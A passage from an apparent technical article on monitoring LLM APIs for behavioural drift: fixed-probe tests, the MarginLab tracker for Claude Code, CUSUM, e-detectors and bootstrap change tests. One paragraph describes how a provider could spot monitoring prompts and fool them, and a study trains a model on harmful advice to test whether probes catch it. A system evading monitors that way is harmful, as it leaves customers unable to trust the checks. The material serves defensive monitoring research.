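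The researchers used a strict rule because nobody had told them when the endpoints really changed and some endpoints were very noisy, so a looser rule might have produced many false alarms. Even with the strict rule, no outside source has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it changes its systems regularly.

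The 37 suspected changes were spread over 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with publicly available weights. Endpoints for these models can change even though anyone can download a fixed copy, because the host chooses the serving software and the numerical precision. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens, so the endpoint did change, but probably without any change in behaviour.

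### When the API returns only text

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned them. Providers can also block the cheapest form of the test by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

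*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a way around this. Its method, B3IT, searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model is almost evenly divided between two or more next tokens. It then samples at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its top choice more strongly. If only two tokens are in contention and their internal scores differ by *d*, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is

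1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When two tokens have exactly equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose a small update moves the scores apart by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises only to 50.5%, and an analyst would need about 157,000 responses from each date to detect the change with 80% power. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises to 88%, and a little over 20 responses from each date would be enough.

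On TinyChange, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. But slow drift is a particular weakness. Once the scores are 0.1 apart, the leading token appears more than 99.99% of the time, and further movement in the same direction leaves the output unchanged. A border input can therefore show that a model has changed, but not by how much. To follow a long drift, an operator would have to keep finding new border inputs, and would then be comparing the model with its recent self again.

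*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* also needs only text, and uses ordinary natural-language prompts. It accumulates evidence so that an operator can check the result continuously while still controlling the false alarm rate. The paper presents its method as a complement to tests of particular abilities, which are more informative about those abilities but too expensive to run across many models and providers.

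### MarginLab's record of Claude Code

The MarginLab tracker follows one of those abilities by giving Claude Code about 50 software engineering tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark every day and recording how many it completes. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the operators as saying that they always use the latest release of the tool and the best available Claude model. The harness can therefore change while the tasks stay fixed. A customer can use the results to see whether the product is getting worse, but not whether the model or the software around it caused the decline.

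In late January 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4 percentage points over a month, according to a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage. A member of the Claude Code team replied that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. He added that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many tasks, and that the company had since added tests for this fault.

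This explanation fits a short dip better than a month-long decline. Commenters noted that the chart began on 8 January and that the page was last updated on the 29th, a span of 22 days. If the fault affected two or three of those days, the success rate on them would have had to fall by roughly 30 to 45 points to lower the 22-day average by 4. There is no sign in the discussion of a drop that large.

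The decline may also have been chance. At 50 tasks a day, 22 days give at most 1,100 results. With a success rate near 55%, a 4-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors if the baseline is exact. If the baseline comes from another 1,100 results, the same fall is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. Commenters complained at the time that the tracker seemed to account for uncertainty in the new figure but not in the old one.

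*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later thresholds for a significant change. The other columns below show the standard formula's results for a success rate of about 55%.

| Tasks in the current period | Tracker's threshold | Baseline known exactly | Baseline from an equal number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | ±13.8 points | ±13.8 | ±19.5 |
| 350 (one week) | ±4.8 points | ±5.2 | ±7.4 |
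| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.3 points | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |

Suppose the true success rate falls by one percentage point a week. Comparing each week with the previous one would flag a change about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. Comparing two consecutive four-week periods would detect the decline about 57% of the time, but only after eight weeks.

These calculations treat every task as a fresh draw, which overstates the standard error if the same 50 tasks recur each day. Suppose the tool completes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average is still 55%, but the standard error of a day's score is 5.0 points instead of 7.0, because the difficulty of the tasks no longer varies. Fixed prompts therefore reduce sampling noise as well as removing the effect of changes in the traffic mix.

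In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Repeating the same tasks reduces the randomness, and adding tasks does too while covering more kinds of work. Both are expensive. The tracker's developer estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, several hundred times the cost of a full year of log-probability tracking.

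AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* describes another public tracker, which combines a detector for sustained declines in daily results with an hourly check on two fixed probes. The hourly check compares the latest scores with those of the previous week and is meant to catch a sudden collapse. Its baseline moves with the model, so the daily detector has to catch slow drift. That detector needs ten days of results on the current version of the tests before it can raise an alarm, so revising the tests during a drift could leave it without part of the record.

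### What fixed prompts leave out

Suppose a share v_k of the probe set belongs to slice *k*. The measured rate is then

F(t) = Σ v_k b_k(t),

where b_k(t) is the system's behaviour on the probes in that slice. Users can't alter v_k by asking for different things. They can't alter the prompts within a slice either, so a move from questions about diet to questions about drug doses has no effect on F. For a customer worried about being misled by traffic, this is as clean a comparison as they can get.

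But if a slice has no probes, v_k is zero and changes in the model's behaviour on that slice cannot affect F. For example, if the probe set contains only short coding and health questions, and long tasks with tools have grown to 40% of traffic, a 10-point fall in success on those tasks would lower the aggregate success rate by 4 points without changing the probe results.

In spring 2026, faults in Claude Code gave its users worse answers but did not affect the API, so log-probability tracking through the API would correctly have shown no change. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. This should help with changes that its staff know they are making.

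Whether fixed prompts reveal drift can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to his probes were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A clear shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who ran the probes only with reasoning on could therefore see stable results for months and miss a change that appears when reasoning is switched off, for example to save money.

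In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though two of them clearly shifted. A fixed probe set therefore needs a separate result for each behaviour, because stable behaviours can hide shifts in the others. Kaplan altered the models deliberately, so his results show that drift can go undetected in these ways, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

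The opposite error is to treat any difference in outputs as a change in the behaviour of interest. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared two measures of output change, one of the typical difference and one of the most extreme differences, with task performance. Neither measure had much association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. However, large extreme differences coincided with a declining pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests longer command-line tasks.

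A plausible reason is that small faults accumulate over a long task. If each step has a 0.5% chance of going irreparably wrong, a 50-step task succeeds about 78% of the time. At 1%, it succeeds about 61% of the time. The same increase on a single-step question would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, which few benchmarks could detect. Still, *Ventor-QTest* reports only that the two occurred together. Its finding on science questions is also a reason not to use output distance as a substitute for measuring success.

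Cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run expensive ones, which is how Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs. This works for slow drift only if the cheap test uses a fixed reference. Otherwise the cheap test may never trigger the expensive one, so the operator should run the expensive test on a schedule, whatever the cheap test shows.

A provider that recognised the monitoring prompts could also interfere with the comparison by treating those prompts consistently or by storing old log probabilities and returning them. Chauvin and colleagues think this would not be worth the risk to a provider's reputation, and there is no evidence that anyone has done it. Changing the prompts from time to time would make such interference harder, and would also help when the probe set no longer resembles what users ask.

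If the operator replaces the prompts, later results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the old and new sets are run together for a while. If the system refuses 3.0% of the old prompts and 4.2% of the new ones in the same weeks, the 1.2-point gap comes from the prompts. Subtracting that gap from later results makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones, as long as the gap stays the same. The overlap has to be long enough to measure the gap accurately, because an error of half a point would look like half a point of drift.

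## Alarms for a sudden break in a running stream

An operator who measures a refusal rate every day, on live traffic or fixed probes, has to decide each time whether the latest result justifies an alarm. Statisticians first worked on this problem for factory quality control, and most of the methods they developed are designed to detect sudden breaks.

### Testing again every day

Suppose an assistant normally refuses 5% of requests and the operator grades 1,000 responses a day. The standard error of one day's rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the day's rate exceeds 6.13%. Even if nothing changes, the operator can expect a false alarm every 20 days on average.

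Pooling the data as they arrive reduces the false positives from repeated testing but doesn't eliminate them. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained this to doctors running clinical trials. Testing the accumulated data ten times at the 5% level raises the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Ten tests on separate batches would raise it to about 40%, but accumulated data overlap from one test to the next, so the false positives tend to coincide. McPherson showed that running each of the ten tests at the 1.07% level brings the overall rate back to 5%, provided the investigators fix the number and timing of the tests in advance.

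Unlike a trial, a deployed model may run indefinitely, so any constant daily false-alarm rate, however small, will eventually produce a false alarm. Designers of sequential monitors therefore often control the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length. For the daily test above, it is 20 days. The operator could lengthen it to 930 days by raising the critical value from 6.13% to 7.12%.

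Even then, 930 days is only the average wait for a false alarm, and actual waits vary widely. The chance of a false alarm is about 6% in the first 60 days and about a third in the first year. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), the average run length is an acceptable measure of false alarms when observations are independent and identically distributed, but not necessarily otherwise. If a service has quiet months and erratic ones, for example, most of its false alarms could fall in the erratic months.

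A rule that compares each reading separately with a limit is a Shewhart chart, one of the oldest monitoring methods. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores all earlier readings. Three days in a row at 6.5% would not trigger an alarm under the stricter rule, even though three days that high would occur by chance only about three times in a million.

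### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. The method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates one number each day:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with S_0 = 0,

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is the reading on day *t* and m is the reference level, the rate the operator expects if nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance k every day makes the sum tend to fall while the process stays at m. The threshold h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long run of low readings from pushing the sum below zero, which would delay the alarm after a later rise.

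In the example below, m is 5%, k is 0.34 percentage points (half a standard error of a day's rate) and h is 3.45 percentage points (five standard errors).

| Day | Refusal rate | Rate minus m and k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | +0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4.7% | −0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.1% | +0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.9% | +0.56 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 5.2% | −0.14 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 6.8% | +1.46 | 2.64 |
| 7 | 6.3% | +0.96 | 3.60 (alarm) |

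None of the seven readings reaches 7.12%, so the Shewhart chart with the same average run length raises no alarm. Some retrospective tests also use cumulative sums.

This version detects only rises. To detect falls as well, the operator keeps a second sum with the signs reversed, which roughly halves the average run length. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that the Page-Hinkley test, which machine learning researchers often use, is mathematically equivalent to the quality engineer's CUSUM.

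The usual advice is to set k to half the size of the step that the operator most wants to detect. The reason comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a reading is under two hypotheses. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the rate steps from m to m + δ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one reading is then

(δ/σ²) × (x_t − m − δ/2).

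When k = δ/2, CUSUM adds this quantity each day, without the constant in front. The amount added averages −δ/2 a day before the step and +δ/2 afterwards. With a step of one standard error and a threshold h of five standard errors, the sum therefore takes about ten days to reach h.

Raising h adds relatively little delay. Knoth's manual page for *xcusum.arl*, a program that calculates average run lengths, reproduces published values for a two-sided CUSUM. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, both in standard errors, the CUSUM runs for an average of 168 readings before a false alarm and takes 8.4 to detect a step of one standard error. Raising h to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about two readings to the delay.

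*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes k = 0.5 and h = 4 as common settings. An operator who uses them to watch for shifts in both directions can expect a false alarm every five or six months with daily readings, or every week with hourly readings.

### What the optimality result covers

Page justified CUSUM by intuition, and proofs of its optimality came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, considered monitors with at least a given average run length and compared their worst expected delay across all possible change dates and earlier readings. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay as the required run length grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal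 Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, even without a very long run length.

The theorem applies to a step between two known distributions, with independent readings before and after the change. An operator rarely knows the second distribution, so a chart with k = δ/2 is optimal for one size of step and only reasonable for others. The criterion is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the change arrives when the sum is at the value that delays detection most. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* describes a short average delay for every possible change date at once as a more natural goal.

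The first distribution is uncertain too. The value of m is either a target or an estimate from a reference period, and any error in the estimate affects every later reading. If the operator estimates m from ten days of data, its standard error is 0.22 points. An estimate that is too low by that much cuts the average run length from about 930 days to about 95. With 90 days of data, the standard error is a third as large, and an estimate one standard error too low gives an average run length of around 400 days.

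The frequency of false alarms depends on how much the daily rates vary. The standard deviation of 0.69 points comes from the formula for independent responses, which doesn't fit real traffic well. If the standard deviation is 1.0 point instead, the same k and h give a false alarm about every 84 days. The operator should therefore estimate σ from the variation between days in the reference period.

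When readings don't follow a normal distribution, the actual average run length can differ greatly from the nominal one, according to *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009). The paper replaces the single threshold h with a series of thresholds that depend on how long ago the sum was last at zero, and estimates each one by bootstrap. With a 5% refusal rate, the average of 1,000 responses is close enough to normal for this to matter little. It would matter for the harassment rate that Williams and colleagues measured at OpenAI, about 56 cases per 100,000 responses, because a daily sample of 1,000 would usually contain one case or none.

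### A 60-day rise in refusals

CUSUM can detect gradual change, although none of the optimality theory covers that case. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013), a set of university course notes, even describes detecting a gradual shift or trend as CUSUM's primary use.

Suppose the assistant's refusal rate rises evenly from 5% to 8% over 60 days, or 0.05 percentage points a day, and the operator still grades 1,000 responses a day. The difference between two consecutive days has a standard error of √2 × 0.69, or about 0.97 points, which is nearly 20 times the daily rise. A one-sided test at the 5% level that compares each day with the day before would raise an alarm on about 5.5% of days, compared with 5% if the rate were constant. Over 60 days, that is an average of about 3.3 alarms instead of 3.0.

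Consider a CUSUM with m fixed at 5%, k = 0.5 and h = 5, where k and h are in daily standard errors. In the same units, the daily rise is β = 0.05/0.69, or about 0.073. Without noise, the reading on day *t* is βt above the reference, and the amount added to the sum is βt − k. This is negative until t = k/β, so the sum stays at zero for about the first seven days.

After that the additions grow steadily. By day *t* the sum is approximately the area under the line βu − k between u = k/β and u = t, which is

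S_t ≈ (β/2) × (t − k/β)².

Setting this equal to h and solving for *t* gives the time of the alarm:

t = k/β + √(2h/β) ≈ 6.9 + 11.7 ≈ 19 days.

The refusal rate is then about 5.95%, less than a third of the way to 8%. A Shewhart chart with the same average run length of 930 days would take until day 25 to have a better than even chance of raising an alarm.

Noise in the readings usually makes the CUSUM alarm go off slightly earlier, because the sum is often already above zero when the slope begins. Knoth's *xDcusum.arl* gives average delays that include noise, taken from work by Zou, Liu and Wang in 2009. With k = 0.5 and h = 5.62, a rise of 0.05 standard errors a day takes 21.6 days to detect on average, whereas the approximation gives 25.0. For a rise of 0.1, the figures are 14.7 and 15.6. The average delay in the refusal example is therefore probably nearer 17 days than 19.

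The same table shows how the allowance k affects the detection of slow drift. For three charts with equal average run lengths, a rise of 0.005 standard errors a day takes 87 days to detect with k = 0.25, 99 days with k = 0.5 and 112 days with k = 0.75. When the rise is a hundred times faster, the order reverses, but the delays differ by less than two days. An operator who is mainly concerned about slow drift should therefore choose a smaller allowance and a higher threshold.

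The alarm also provides an estimated date for the change, but this date is misleading when the change is gradual. After a sudden change, the last day the sum was at zero is a natural estimate of when it happened. In the refusal example, the sum leaves zero about a week after the rise began, so an engineer who searches the deployment log for a change on day 7 may find nothing or blame an unrelated update.

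### Fixed and rolling references

The CUSUM detects the slope because its reference stays at 5% while the rate moves away from it. Many operators prefer a rolling reference, such as the average of the previous week, because it adapts to seasons and planned updates without maintenance. But on a slope, the reference rises with the rate.

If the reference is the average of the previous W days, a steady rise widens the gap between today's rate and the reference until the gap equals (W + 1)/2 days' worth of change, after which it stops growing.

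| Reference | Average gap on day 30 | Compared with the allowance of 0.34 points |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 0.05 points | Below |
| Average of previous 7 days | 0.20 points | Below |
| Average of previous 28 days | 0.73 points | Above |
| Fixed at 5% | 1.50 points | Above, and still growing |

When the gap is smaller than k, the sum tends to fall back to zero however long the slope continues. With a seven-day reference, the refusal rate could climb from 5% to 8% and beyond without the sum ever building up steadily. Ignoring noise, a 28-day reference gives an alarm on day 24, five days later than the fixed reference.

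A longer rolling window can detect slower drift, but some drift will always be too slow for it. If the same three-point rise took 240 days, the gap from a 28-day reference would settle at 0.18 points, below the allowance, while the fixed reference would give an alarm after about 51 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a very short rolling reference in its live rule, which compared neighbouring 24-hour windows.

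A reference can also start rolling by accident. Suppose the operator releases an update every two weeks and re-estimates m each time because the old level may no longer apply. The refusal example needs about 19 days to raise an alarm, so a reset every 14 days would usually erase the evidence before it reached the threshold. The operator can avoid this by keeping a second chart that always compares the system with the original reference period. That chart will also respond to deliberate changes, so someone has to decide whether the total change since the start is acceptable.

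### E-detectors

CUSUM's average run length depends on assumptions about the readings that an operator may be unable to check. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, offer a guarantee that needs fewer of them. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative and that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. In words, the expected score at the moment of stopping is never more than the expected number of readings taken.

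If the operator raises an alarm once M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. This is because M is at least 1/α at the alarm, and the expected waiting time is at least as large as the expected value of M at that point. The operator can therefore set the threshold without simulating the process or fitting a distribution.

A version for refusals is easy to build. Say the operator wants to know when the chance of a refusal has risen above 5%, and picks 6% as a change worth detecting. Each refusal multiplies a daily factor L by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, and each response that is not a refusal multiplies it by 0.94/0.95, or about 0.989. If the chance of a refusal is 5%, these multipliers average exactly one. If it is lower, they average less than one. At the end of each day the score becomes

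M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1).

A day with 50 refusals in 1,000 responses multiplies the score by about 0.39, and a day with 60 multiplies it by about 2.7. With the alarm threshold at 930, to match the CUSUM, the 60-day rise sets off this e-detector on day 20, again ignoring noise. In this example, the stronger guarantee delays the alarm by about a day.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers game, because the basketball team's results varied too much between seasons for a standard model. They treated an average difference of −1 or lower as the old state and one above +1 as an improvement. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

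The method does not require independent or identically distributed readings, but some kinds of dependence still violate its conditions. The refusal version requires that while the system is unchanged, the chance of a refusal given everything that came before never exceeds 5%. A user who rephrases a refused request breaks this condition, because the next response is more likely than usual to be a refusal. Grading a small random sample of all traffic makes such retries rare among the readings, but it doesn't help when the normal refusal rate is higher for a whole day.

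An operator whose normal days sometimes reach 5.7% would need to set the ceiling there instead of at 5%. With 7% as the change worth detecting, the alarm in the 60-day example would then sound around day 36. The extra delay is reasonable because the operator has decided that anything up to 5.7% counts as normal.

Shin and colleagues also describe a version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a much stricter guarantee than a long average run length. Its detection delay typically grows with the time the system has run before the change. For a service meant to run for years, a long average run length is usually the more practical target.

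### Alarms caused by traffic alone

A fixed reference makes slow drift visible, whatever its cause. In the earlier example, the assistant refuses 1% of coding requests and 9% of health requests, so its aggregate refusal rate is 5% when each kind makes up half of its traffic. If the health share rises evenly from 50% to 87.5% over 60 days, the aggregate rate rises evenly to 8%, although the assistant treats every request exactly as before.

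The CUSUM again gives an alarm after about 19 days, when the health share has reached about 62%. No choice of k or h can prevent this without also hiding a real change of the same size, since the daily refusal counts have the same distribution in both cases. The e-detector has the same limitation.

A shorter rolling reference would silence this alarm, but it would also silence one caused by a stricter model. The operator could instead run the CUSUM on a fixed probe set, or use a weighted conformal monitor, which is designed to adjust for the shift in inputs as data arrive.

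The operator could also run a separate CUSUM for each slice. Each chart's reference level would then stay correct when the traffic mix between slices changed, but testing several charts at once would produce more false alarms. Ten independent charts, each with an average run length of 930 days, would together raise a false alarm about every 93 days. If the slices were equal in size, each chart would also have only a tenth of the data, so its daily standard error would be about three times as large and the same slope would take longer to detect.

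## Bootstrap tests for a parameter that changes slowly

Many behaviour measures combine several averages, and those averages can drift while the measure stays constant. Suppose an operator tracks the share of a coding assistant's tool calls that fail. Over a year, the average session grows from 10 tool calls to 20, and the average number of failed calls per session grows from 0.5 to 1.0. The failure rate is still 5%, but a CUSUM of failed calls per session would give an alarm.

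*Functional estimation and change detection for nonstationary time series* by Fabian Mies develops a retrospective test of whether a measure computed from underlying averages stayed constant, even if the averages themselves drifted. The test can detect both slow and sudden changes in that measure.

### What has to stay constant

Let *u* be the fraction of the record that has passed, running from 0 to 1, and let μ(u) be the list of underlying averages at that point. The parameter is f(μ(u)), where *f* is a smooth function. In the example, μ(u) contains the average number of failed calls, *x*, and the average number of calls, *y*, and f(x, y) = x/y. The null hypothesis is

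f(μ(u)) = f(μ(0)) for every *u* from 0 to 1.

The averages in μ(u) may change as long as f(μ(u)) stays constant. A test of whether μ(u) itself stayed constant would be simpler, but it would reject in the tool-call example.

Many other measures fit this form. The variance of a set of scores is the average squared score minus the square of the average score. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and an earlier one, is a function of five averages. Regression coefficients are also functions of averages, and the refusal rate within one slice of traffic is a ratio of averages. Medians and other quantiles don't fit, so this test can't check whether the median response time has changed.

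### From observations to a cumulative sum

The first step is to estimate μ at each point in the record. Mies uses a trailing window, so the estimate μ̂ is the average of the most recent *k* observations.

The plug-in method, which computes f(μ̂) at every point and adds up the results, has two biases. The first arises because the window looks back, so μ̂ lags behind the parameter whenever the parameter is moving. This bias is roughly proportional to k/n, where *k* is the number of observations in the window and *n* is the number in the whole record. The second arises because *f* is usually curved, so errors in μ̂ don't cancel out. This bias is proportional to 1/k. For example, the variance of 25 independent scores around their own mean is 4% too low on average.

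A shorter window reduces the first bias and increases the second. The best compromise is a window of about √n observations, which leaves a bias of about 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, that is roughly 1%, about the same as the random error. More data reduces the bias and the random error at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible by comparison. A constant bias would not harm a test for change, but this one depends on the noise and the drift, which may change during the year.

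Mies removes most of the bias with a linear correction. For each observation X_t, the method computes

c_t = f(μ̂) + Df(μ̂) × (X_t − μ̂),

where Df(μ̂) lists how quickly *f* changes as each average changes. For the tool-call failure rate, this simplifies to

c_t = r̂ + (failed calls − r̂ × calls) / ŷ,

where r̂ is the failure rate in the window and ŷ is the average number of calls per session. Suppose the window shows a 5% failure rate and 15 calls per session, and the next session has 30 calls, of which 3 fail. At 5%, the expected number of failures is 1.5. The excess of 1.5, divided by 15, is 0.10, so c_t is 0.15. Other sessions fall short of expectation, and if the failure rate really is steady, the c_t average about 5% however long the sessions become.

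The correction helps because X_t is a current observation. It reduces the first bias, which comes from an outdated window, from about k/n to about (k/n)². The operator can then use a longer window, which reduces the second bias. With 10,000 observations and a window of 400, ignoring constants, the first bias falls from 0.04 to 0.0016 and the second is 0.0025. Both are well below the random error of about 0.01.

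The estimate μ̂ must also be computed from a window that ends slightly before X_t. If the window included X_t or observations close to it, the errors in μ̂ and X_t would be correlated and their product would not average to zero. Mies therefore uses the window that ended *L* observations earlier. The lag *L* should be just long enough for the dependence between observations to fade.

The method then adds up the corrected values and subtracts a straight line to the endpoint:

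M(u) = (1/n) Σ c_t, summed over the first *un* observations,

T(u) = M(u) − u × M(1).

(The full formula also accounts for the initial observations that fill the first window.) If the parameter is constant, M(u) grows in a straight line apart from noise, and T(u) stays near zero. The test statistic T* is the largest absolute value of T(u).

Suppose the failure rate instead rises steadily from 4% to 6% over the year. The average for the year is 5%, so M(1) is 0.05, and the straight line is at 0.025 halfway through the year. But the average in the first half is 4.5%, so M(½) is 0.0225 and T(½) is −0.0025. With 10,000 sessions and independent failures, the critical value at the 10% level would be about 0.0007, so the test would almost certainly detect this rise.

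The linear correction has no effect on a plain rate, such as the share of all requests refused. For such a rate, *f* leaves the average unchanged, so Df is 1 and c_t = μ̂ + X_t − μ̂ = X_t. The procedure then reduces to a retrospective CUSUM of the raw readings with a bootstrap critical value.

### The multiplier bootstrap

Mies finds the critical value with a multiplier bootstrap, which builds its artificial records as follows:

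1. At each point *t*, take the next *b* observations and compute Df(μ̂) × (X − μ̂) for each, using the lagged estimate.
2. Add up these *b* values and divide by √b.
3. Multiply the result by a random number from the standard normal distribution, drawing a new number for each *t*.
4. Accumulate the products, divide by √n, subtract the straight line to the endpoint, and record the largest absolute value.
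5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times with new random numbers.

Mies used 1,000 repetitions. The operator compares the resulting critical value with √n × T*.

Block sums are larger when neighbouring observations tend to err in the same direction, so the artificial records reproduce this dependence. Block sums are also larger in noisy months, which makes the artificial records noisy in the same months. The random multipliers are equally likely to be positive or negative, so a steady rise in the real data doesn't appear as a steady rise in the artificial records.

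A real change can weaken some older tests by inflating their estimate of the noise, which raises the critical value. Mies proves that the bootstrap avoids this problem in large samples, even when the parameter jumps. Another theorem shows that if the record is stationary, meaning that none of its statistical properties change, the estimator is as precise in large samples as one built on that assumption.

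### How it performed in simulations

Mies first tested for changes in the autocorrelation between neighbouring readings. The standard deviation of the simulated noise swung between 0.5 and 1.5, and the shape of its distribution changed 70% of the way through. A good test should not be affected by either change. The autocorrelation either stayed at 0.2 or rose linearly from there to 0.3 or 0.7.

Mies compared the test with one from Dette, Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series*. They designed theirs for sudden changes in correlation, but it can also detect gradual ones. Mies ran both tests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% on 5,000 simulated records of each kind. The figures for Mies's test use the shortest lag tried, which performed best.

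| Observations | Mies: no change | Mies: 0.2 to 0.7 | Mies: 0.2 to 0.3 | Dette and colleagues: no change | Dette and colleagues: 0.2 to 0.7 | Dette and colleagues: 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4% | 4% | 50% | 54% | 49% |
| 500 | 5% | 49% | 7% | 18% | 67% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 89% | 11% | 13% | 91% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 100% | 46% | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 100% | 76% | 7% | 100% | 78% |

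With 100 observations, neither test is useful. Mies's test almost never rejects, and the rival rejects about half the time whether or not anything has changed. With 1,000 observations, both detect the large rise about 90% of the time, but they detect the small one only slightly more often than they give false alarms. The small rise takes about 10,000 observations to detect reliably, and at that sample size the two tests perform almost equally well. The reasons to prefer Mies's test are therefore that it controls false alarms in smaller samples and applies to a wider range of parameters.

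The simulations also compared how well the linear correction and the plug-in method estimate the average autocorrelation. When the autocorrelation rose from 0.2 to 0.7 over 5,000 observations, the plug-in estimate was too low by 0.031 on average, and the corrected estimate was off by 0.002. But with 100 observations, the plug-in estimate had the smaller overall error.

In a second set of simulations, Mies tested for changes in regression coefficients. An operator might use such a coefficient to measure how much a task's chance of success falls with each extra file it involves. The covariance of the two simulated inputs kept changing, and the noise became more autocorrelated over time. With the shortest lag and 1,000 observations, the test gave false alarms in 4% of records. It detected a gradual doubling of the coefficient 45% of the time and a gradual rise of one third 9% of the time. With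 10,000 observations, these figures rose to 8%, 100% and 58%. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025) offers a more specialised test for changes in regression coefficients, one that allows the variance of the errors to change suddenly or smoothly.

These simulations show that the test can detect a slope without responding to drift in nuisance features. None of them used data from a language model. They also didn't include an abrupt-break monitor, so they can't show whether the test detects a slope sooner or more often than a CUSUM monitor would.

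Mies's only example with real data used 23,400 second-by-second returns of the MDAX, a German share index, from a single day in 2016. The test for a change in autocorrelation gave a p-value of 0.167. A few very large price movements had made the estimate noisy, so Mies applied a transformation that shrinks extreme values, and the p-value fell to 0.027. Because Mies chose the transformation after seeing the first result, the second is weaker evidence than a planned test would give. Token counts and costs per session could have the same problem, since a few very large sessions can dominate them, but yes-or-no measures such as refusals have no extreme values.

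### Choosing the lag and the blocks

The operator has to choose the lag *L* by hand. In the simulations, Mies set it to different multiples of the squared natural logarithm of *n*, which gave lags from 5 to 48 for 1,000 observations. With a lag of 5, the test detected the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in 89% of records. With a lag of 48, it detected the rise in only 18%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 6% to 1%. In records of only 100 observations, however, a long lag caused 26% false alarms. Mies also set the block length *b* equal to the lag, so these results don't show which of the two mattered more.

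Traffic from a language model makes this choice harder. A year of daily refusal rates contains only 365 observations, which the simulations suggest is too few to detect even a large change in a complicated parameter. Treating each graded response as an observation would give 365,000 a year at 1,000 responses a day. But the same formula would then give blocks of about 17 responses, which cover less than half an hour.

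Blocks that short can't capture differences between whole days. Suppose the daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, while independent responses would give only 0.69. Short blocks would reflect only the smaller figure, so the critical value would be about 30% too low. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% would then have an actual rate of about 47%. The operator could use blocks that cover several days, but no published simulation appears to have tested this on records like these.

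The test needs long records even when the blocks are well chosen. Mies proves that the smallest detectable change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so in large samples, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as much data. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to a single use of the test, not to weekly repeats.

### Sudden jumps in a nuisance feature

The theory behind the test requires the trailing window to track μ closely. More precisely, its squared errors, added up over the whole record, must become small compared with √n. Mies's Proposition 3.1 gives a bound on the average squared error of the window:

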